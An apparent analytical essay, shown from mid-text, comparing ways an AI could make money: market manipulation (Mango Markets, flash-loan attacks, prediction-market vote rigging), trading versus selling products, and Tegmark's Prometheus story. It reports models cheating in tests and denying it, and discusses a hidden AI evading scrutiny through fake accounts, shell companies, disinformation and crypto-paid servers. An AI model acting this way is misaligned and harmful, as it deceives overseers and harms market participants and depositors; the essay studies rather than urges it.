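These seven models are much weaker than today's best, for which the evidence comes from other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder reports that they cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When asked afterwards, most would not admit having done anything wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In July 2026, Anthropic described simulations in which leading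 models, acting as agents, helped users commit fraud. But the Claude models in Nandi and colleagues' trading simulation, described earlier, triggered no spoofing alerts. None of these tests repeated the merger scenario, so they do not show how often a current leading model would act on the tip.

The models also only had to deceive a manager who read their reports. A real broker's records would show that they had bought shares just before a merger announcement, the kind of timing that exposed the Heinz trade.

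### What supervisors do with AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to look through a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), says the FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" that would speed up the monitoring of wholesale markets. In October 2026, Rathi said agents could also review cases and point out gaps in the evidence. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that human specialists would still judge whether an AI had manipulated a market, and that the speech gave no timetable.

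American regulators are at a similar stage. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said in October that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Later that month it held a forum on autonomous trading agents. The agenda covered which CFTC requirements apply when an agent trades on somebody's behalf, but included no new rule (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026). *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the CFTC's staff and enforcement actions have fallen sharply.

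Private firms are also watching more closely. *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* (Cohen, 2026) describes software that links employees' messages on Slack and Telegram to their bets on prediction markets. The software could expose an employee who fronted for an AI and discussed the scheme at work, but it would do little against an AI that used no employee and sent no messages.

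Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that testing a program once before use is not enough if it keeps learning. They propose controls that run beside each model and act within milliseconds, further checks by the firm, independent audits, and agents run by regulators that look across many firms for signs of collusion. The regulators' agents might notice a pattern that no single firm could see. But the plan depends on trading firms installing the controls and sharing data, so it would work best on AI systems whose owners already obey the law.

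### Mango Markets

Decentralised finance lacks many of these checks. It replaces exchanges and lenders with programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. To use them, a user usually needs only a cryptographic key, which an AI can hold as easily as a person.

Mango Markets was a decentralised platform that let users borrow against the current market value of their positions. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there and used them to take opposite sides of a contract that tracked the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. Reports at the time put the contract at about 483 million tokens, worth $18 million at 3.8 cents each. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which drove up the price that Mango used.

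Each 10-cent rise in the token's price added $48 million to one of Eisenberg's accounts and took the same amount from his other account. His gains and losses cancelled out, but Mango let him borrow against the winning account, and the losing account could not pay what it owed. At about 27 cents a token, the winning account had a paper gain of $110 million, and the price briefly went much higher. He later sold tokens, which pushed the price down again, and borrowed against the other account too. WilmerHale says he borrowed effectively all the assets on the platform.

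This was a version of the linked-contract scheme described earlier, except that Eisenberg took the money as a loan instead of a settlement payment, so he did not need to sell the contract or wait for it to expire. The money came from Mango's depositors, who had not chosen to trade with him.

Four days later he publicly defended what he called a "highly profitable trading strategy", and he returned $67 million of the money, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. American authorities arrested him that December, in what Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) describes as the first American criminal case over cryptocurrency manipulation. A jury convicted him of three offences in April 2024, but the judge threw out all three verdicts in May 2025.

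| Charge | Judge's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud and commodities manipulation | Vacated the convictions | Prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York |
| Wire fraud | Acquitted | Eisenberg had not made a false statement |

The judge did find that Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price, and WilmerHale says prosecutors could bring those charges in another district. The wire fraud ruling matters more for an AI. Mango's program measured the collateral's market value itself, and the judge found no rule requiring borrowers to repay, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it. On this reasoning, an AI that manipulated prices to borrow from an automated lender might have committed market manipulation but not fraud.

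Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports their argument that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set conditions for loans. They also argue that the program was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, because people controlled it and paused it in response to the scheme.

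### Moving the price of a small token

Small tokens are cheap to manipulate because their markets hold little money. Many decentralised exchanges replace the order book with a pool of tokens and dollars. A common type keeps the product of the two amounts constant and sets the price at the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens. To multiply the price by m, a buyer must pay Y(√m − 1), where Y is the initial number of dollars in the pool.

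Take a pool with 10 million tokens and $1 million, which makes each token worth 10 cents:

| New price | Money needed | Loss if others restore the old price before the buyer sells |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $414,000 | $188,000 |
| 40 cents | $1,000,000 | $667,000 |
| $1.00 | $2,160,000 | $1,760,000 |

If nobody else trades in between, the buyer can sell the tokens back and recover everything except fees. Some blockchains allow this through flash loans, which need no collateral but which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The borrower can buy tokens, use the false price to take money from a lender, sell the tokens and repay the loan before anyone can respond. If any step fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. An AI could therefore attempt the scheme with almost no money of its own. In February 2020, attackers used flash loans twice against the lender bZx and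 made a little under $1 million in total.

Lenders can protect themselves by averaging prices over time, taking them from several exchanges, and limiting loans against small tokens. Averaging works well against flash loans because the false price must then last longer than one transaction. Someone with their own capital, like Eisenberg, can still try to hold the price up for longer.

The blockchain also keeps a public record of every transfer. Anyone converting cryptocurrency to ordinary money usually has to use an exchange that checks identities, and the companies that issue the largest dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. An AI could avoid some of these obstacles by paying for servers directly in cryptocurrency.

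### Changing the result of a bet

On a prediction market, a manipulator can change the outcome rather than the price. Levin and colleagues distinguish this from trading on confidential information. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet about $84,000 on whether he would say them. In September 2026, the CFTC warned platforms that bets on what someone will say, or which events they will attend, carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

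A manipulator can also corrupt the process that decides how a contract settles. Polymarket, a large prediction market, has settled disputed contracts through a vote by holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025, one contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month. It settled as "yes" although there was no agreement. Reports said that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. The holder needed tokens worth several million dollars to do this, but still owned them afterwards. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused refunds.

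In the best-known recent case involving inside information, one Polymarket account won more than $400,000 in January 2026 on bets placed shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Terry Duffy, who runs the exchange company CME, cited the case when he warned the CFTC about contracts open to manipulation (Alois (2026), in *CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee Meeting*). But buying a contract because one knows a raid is coming does not create a false price. Levin and colleagues explain that, under the CFTC's rule, such a trade is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An AI that predicted the raid from public flight records would simply be an informed trader.

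### How much these markets could yield

The cases differ enormously in size:

| Case | Method | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase call, 2025 | Saying the words people had bet on | $84,000 in bets |
| Maduro's capture, 2026 | Apparent inside information | More than $400,000 won |
| Ukraine minerals deal, 2025 | Voting for a false result | About $7 million traded |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Pushing up a token's price | About $110 million borrowed |

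A manipulator cannot win more on a prediction contract than other people will bet against the manipulator's position. Contracts whose outcome one person can decide tend to be small. Events such as national elections attract far more money but are much harder to influence. One trader made roughly $85 million on Polymarket from the 2024 American presidential election, but did so by forecasting the result.

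An automated lender can lose everything its depositors have put in, but only once. DL News shows that deposits in Mango plunged after the scheme. Decentralised finance held more than $100 billion in late 2025, but an attacker could reach only the part that relied on prices they could afford to manipulate. Attacking ten more lenders like Mango would yield about $1.1 billion, but each attack would give the remaining lenders a reason to change their rules.

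A hacker who steals the keys to an account can take the money without trading, so price impact and wary opponents do not limit the theft. Eisenberg, by contrast, used Mango's functions as its programmers had written them, and his profit depended on moving a price. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly 14 times what Eisenberg borrowed from Mango. An AI able to do the same would have little reason to manipulate small tokens, though it would still have to move the stolen money without anyone freezing it.

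## Selling products compared with trading

An AI could also earn money honestly, by doing work that people will pay for. The best-known comparison between this and trading is the fictional story that opens Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Nautilus published an extract as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, the Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus that is extremely good at programming. They set out to make as much money as possible before anyone notices.

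Prometheus starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a real website where businesses pay people small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings. For every dollar the team spends on rented computers, it earns more than two. Customers usually pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day, a return of about 9% an hour. An ordinary investor, Tegmark writes, might be pleased with 9% a year. The team then weighs up other businesses:

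| Business | Return in the story | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Online piecework | 9% an hour | Looks for something else after reaching about $1 million a day |
| Stock market | Better than other investors get, but far below what its own products would earn | Rejects it |
| Computer games | $1 million of computing becomes $250 million in a week, or 3% an hour | Rejects them, because Prometheus might use a game to escape onto the internet |
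| Animated films and series | $10 million a day within a month, over $100 million a day after three | Builds a media company |

Tegmark made these figures up, and nobody could earn 9% an hour for long, because $1,000 would become about $1.9 billion in a week. In the story, the website starts to run short of tasks, so a product can have limited capacity, as a trading strategy can.

Tegmark does not say what Prometheus would have earned on the stock market. In the story, new rules on derivatives, passed after a crash the year before, have limited the Omegas' options there, so we don't learn how well an AI with plenty of leverage would do. The Omegas' method is more useful than their numbers. They ask where the next dollar would earn the most, and ask again whenever a market becomes saturated.

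### Trading programs as a source of danger

Some people who worry about AI takeover expect trading programs to play a larger part. These programs can make money even with little general intelligence, so firms can improve them gradually, and the programs might surpass human ability without anyone planning it. Firms always have a reason to keep improving them, because they lose money to rivals with better programs. Predicting prices also rewards a program for modelling the world in detail, including human psychology. The goal is very easy to specify, since a developer can reward the program for the balance of an account, and the developer might therefore skip safety methods that a vaguer goal would require.

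Critics usually reply that trading is not an especially profitable use of a very capable agent. They argue that the most profitable option is to start a company around a product that changes the world, which a program that can only place orders cannot do. They add that high-speed trading leaves no time for a large neural network to run, while slower traders have to compete with some of the best human forecasters. The point about speed is weak, since a slow AI could design the fast programs and adjust their settings in the background.

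Events have mostly supported the critics. The companies with the most capable general AI earn their money by selling it. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded it and paid for its research out of trading profits. The worry about simple goals is harder to dismiss, because Byrd's program learned to spoof when rewarded only for profit. But that worry is about how a trading program might behave more than how much it could earn.

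### Customers return and losing traders leave

Suppose an AI sells bookkeeping software that saves a small shop $100 a month. The shop pays $20 a month, and the AI spends $5 of that running the software. The AI makes $15 and the shop is $80 better off. Economists call the combined gain of $95 the surplus from the sale. Because the shop gets part of it, the owner will pay again next month and may recommend the software to others.

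If the AI instead makes $15 a month by trading against the shop's owner, the owner loses $15, because trading is zero-sum when gains are measured relative to the market's return. The owner will stop trading if they notice the losses, and may run out of money if they don't. A software company can also use its satisfied customers to attract more, whereas a trader has reason to hide its opponents' losses to avoid scaring off new ones.

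The difference between selling products and trading is less sharp in practice. Day traders in Taiwan kept trading despite their losses, and a farmer who sells wheat in advance is glad to pay for protection against a price collapse. A market maker sells a product, the ability to trade immediately, and its customers return every day even though they pay the spread. The largest trading firms earn some of their income from this service, so their size overstates how much anyone can make by outsmarting people.

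To profit from trading, an AI also has to forecast better than other traders, because prices already reflect their forecasts. An AI that sells bookkeeping only has to do it as well as an accountant, and clients will pay for it even if many other programs could do the same work.

### How much of the gain inventors keep

The main threat to a seller is imitation. Suppose a company finds a way to make a $10 part for $6. While nobody else can do this, it can charge $9.90 and keep almost all of the $4 saving. Once rivals copy the method, they compete the price down towards $6, and buyers get the saving instead. If rivals took a year to copy the method and it stayed in use for 45 years, the company would keep about 2% of the total saving.

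That is close to the real average, according to the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

An AI whose inventions were worth $1 trillion a year to the public would keep only 2.2% of that at Nordhaus's rate, or $22 billion a year. By comparison, all of Taiwan's individual investors together lost roughly $6 billion a year from trading. Manipulators don't always keep a larger share than inventors, since Byrd's spoofing program ended up with less than 1% of what its victims lost.

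Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is an average for American business outside farming, inferred from a model of profits and productivity, so it can't be used to predict the share for any single product. A company with a patented drug can keep much more while the patent lasts. An AI might also keep more if it could improve its products faster than rivals could work out how they functioned. But if it could build a product in a day, a rival with a similar AI might copy it in a day, and the price would soon fall to little more than the cost of computing.

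### Comparing the sizes

High-speed trading shows that a well-known source of trading profit can be small. When a share's price moves on one exchange, some offers on other exchanges are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept them while the firms that made them race to cancel. Ordinary records show only who won. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, also identified the losers, using 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange. The messages covered the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of British companies, over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

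The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price change. All the races together cost investors about $50 for every $1 million of shares traded, or roughly $5 billion a year if the same rate applies to share markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. A newcomer would have to beat specialists who react within millionths of a second, and better reasoning would do little to help it react that fast.

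Trading firms earn far more in total. Jane Street, the firm accused in India, made a record $16.1 billion of net trading revenue in the first quarter of 2026, as 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026) reports. Net trading revenue subtracts the direct costs of trading, but not pay and most other expenses. The firm lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly ten years, but its net trading revenue still exceeded $40 billion over the 12 months to mid-August. 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* gives the same figure for 2026 alone.

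Citadel Securities, another large market maker, had a record $15 billion in net trading revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元* (2026). Citadel, a separate hedge-fund firm, made about $16 billion for its investors in 2022, then the largest annual gain for any hedge-fund manager by LCH Investments' count. Medallion's limited capacity has kept its profits to several billion dollars a year.

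AI companies' sales are larger and have grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current pace) at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic alone reached about $65 billion in September, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. That is about $180 million a day, well above the daily revenue of Tegmark's fictional media company after three months. However, Anthropic was by then five years old and had spent billions of dollars from investors.

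| Business | Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed races in shares, all firms | One year | $5 billion | Money at stake |
| Citadel Securities | January to September 2026 | $15 billion | Net trading revenue |
| Citadel's hedge funds | 2022 | $16 billion | Investors' gains after fees |
| Jane Street | 12 months to mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Net trading revenue |
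| OpenAI and Anthropic | One year at July 2026's pace | $100 billion | Revenue |

The gap between revenue and profit is much wider for AI companies than for trading firms. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion on sales of less than $4 billion, because training and running its models cost so much. Jane Street kept about $6.9 billion of its $10.1 billion net trading revenue as profit in the second quarter of 2025. If it kept the same share of $40 billion in revenue, it would make about $27 billion. Jane Street quite possibly made more profit that year than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

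These figures therefore support the claim that sales of AI can grow faster than trading profits, but not the stronger claim that trading is a small business next to selling AI. Trading profits depend on a limited supply of mistakes and of customers who want to trade, and Jane Street has spent more than 25 years building its share of that supply. Anthropic increased its sales 65-fold in about 20 months by selling something that hardly anyone bought before.

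A company's owners can also get money before the company makes any profit. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, when it was still making large losses, because they expected profits later. A trading fund would find this harder because it would have to convince investors that its strategy would last, without explaining it clearly enough for them to copy.

The two kinds of business have also become hard to separate. 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026) reports that Jane Street owns stakes in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. Jane Street has also added longer-term, hedge-fund-style bets to its market making. So some of its gains may come from other companies' success in selling AI products.

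### What AI agents could earn from work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

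No client pays the agents in this test, so it measures only what they might sell. The original 240 projects cost about $144,000, an average of $600 each. If Claude Fable 5.2 were paid for 41.3% of such projects at every price level, it would bring in about $248 per attempt before computing costs. A thousand attempts a day would bring in about $90 million a year.

Clients might not provide that much work. They spent only about $4 billion in 2024 on Upwork, one of the largest freelance websites, so the agent would need more than 2% of everything sold there. It would also fail nearly 60% of its projects and get bad reviews from those clients. An agent that could predict which jobs it would fail could avoid much of this. Lower prices would be harder to avoid, because anyone can rent the same model and charge less for the same service.

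The trading contests described earlier used older models, so they cannot show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would earn more from freelancing or trading. Still, the improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is clearer progress than any public trading contest has shown.

### When trading has the advantage

Trading suits an AI that wants money quickly, because it can open and close a position within seconds, whereas a new company has to find customers, sign contracts and wait for payment. The start-up's AI on Kalshi made its $2 million without any customers. Trading also needs few people, as Renaissance has shown, though an AI that could answer customers' questions and write its own contracts might not need many employees in other businesses either.

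Starting capital may matter more than either. Trading profits grow with the money in the account, while earnings from work depend on how much computing the AI can use and how many clients it can find. Suppose an AI has $10,000 and 30 days. If it could make 2% a day by trading, it would end up with about $18,000. If it attempted 100 freelance projects a day, it would earn about $740,000 by the estimate above, less the cost of computing. With $100 million, the same 2% would earn $2 million on the first day, provided the market was liquid enough for the trades. An AI with little money would probably do better to work first and trade later.

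Either route could be easier to keep secret. Traders on an exchange do not learn who is on the other side of a trade, and they do not need to advertise. A company with astonishingly good products attracts attention from journalists and competitors. To avoid this attention, Tegmark's team opens thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts under invented names months in advance, sets up shell companies, and attributes its films to fake producers in distant towns. It also hires real screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus, to make the company look normal. People still speculate that the company has a powerful AI, so the team spends part of its revenue on disinformation.

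A sudden trading profit can prompt questions that an ordinary company's monthly income would not, because customers' payments give a hidden AI an innocent explanation for its money. These payments also arrive in many small amounts, so losing one account would cost the AI less than a court order freezing the profit from one large trade.

Whether it sells products or trades, a hidden AI might not keep what it earns, for the reasons given in the previous section. A company also involves more people who could notice something odd than a trading account does. The Omegas in Tegmark's story are human, so they can open bank accounts, sign leases and buy advertisements. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to find people to do all of this for it.

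An AI's legal owner has far fewer problems. The owner can openly sell the AI's services and also trade on its forecasts, so they need to compare the two only when computing power or staff are scarce.

### Betting on an invention

An inventor can also trade on the price changes that an invention will cause. The economist Hirshleifer (1971) illustrated this with Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, in 1794. Whitney spent years trying to stop people from copying it, with little success. But he was the first to know that cotton would soon become much cheaper to process, so he could have bet on the price of cotton, on land suitable for growing it, or on the firms that would store and ship it.

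Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological benefit, the improvement in what people can produce, from the changes in wealth that follow when prices adjust. The two can differ widely in size. For example, a minor improvement to locomotives could lead planners to choose another route for a railway, making some landowners rich and ruining others.

A numerical example in the paper shows how valuable it can be to know something before others do. A person will have 200 units of goods next year if event A happens, or 82.5 if event B happens instead. Anyone can trade claims on these goods in advance. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 if it pays out after A, and 0.5 if it pays out after B.

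| What people know beforehand | What the person has after the first event |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 200 |
| Everyone knows that the first event will happen | 202.5 |
| Only this person knows | 337.5 |

If everyone has the information, the person can add 2.5 units by investing in the right kind of production. A person who alone has it can sell the 82.5 worthless claims at the old price and buy 137.5 useful ones with the money. This gain comes entirely from whoever bought the worthless claims. Friedman concludes in *Accidental Incentives* that a rational speculator might spend a million dollars on information that benefits nobody else.

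The example leaves out price impact, so a real inventor would earn less. But like an honest short seller, an inventor who has taken a position has good reason to publish, since the announcement causes the rest of the price change.

An AI that made many inventions could do this repeatedly. For example, anyone who had known in advance about Anthropic's Cobol announcement could have bet against IBM. A developer with such plans could in principle profit from its rivals' losses as well as its own sales. An AI that secretly traded on its owner's plans would have a legal problem, since using that information would breach a duty to the owner.

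Hirshleifer lists three limits on these profits: the inventor may have little money to bet with, selling the information to richer traders is difficult, and other events can move the same prices. Whitney, for example, could not have been sure that cotton would become cheaper. An AI could raise money to trade with by selling products, and having several inventions would spread its risk. It could also bet against one company while buying shares in similar ones, so that the effects of industry-wide news would largely cancel out.

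The hedge fund Situational Awareness ran into the last of these limits in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded it to bet on companies that would gain from advances in AI. Its returns in the first half of the year were very high. By the end of June, its holdings in the memory-chip companies Micron and SanDisk were worth about $11 billion, a quarter of its net assets. In July, Micron's share price fell by 29% and SanDisk's by 47%.

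The fund had borrowed heavily, so its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its shares to Citadel. 证券时报 reports that Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price. Citadel's main fund was up about 0.45% for July before the deal and finished the month up 5.9%. Jane Street, which had invested in Situational Awareness, lost its gains for the year on that stake, which contributed to its $15 billion loss.

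This doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI, because the fund had borrowed so much that it needed to be right about July as well as about the next several years. An AI that correctly predicted the effects of its own inventions could lose its money in the same way if it borrowed too much before other investors agreed.
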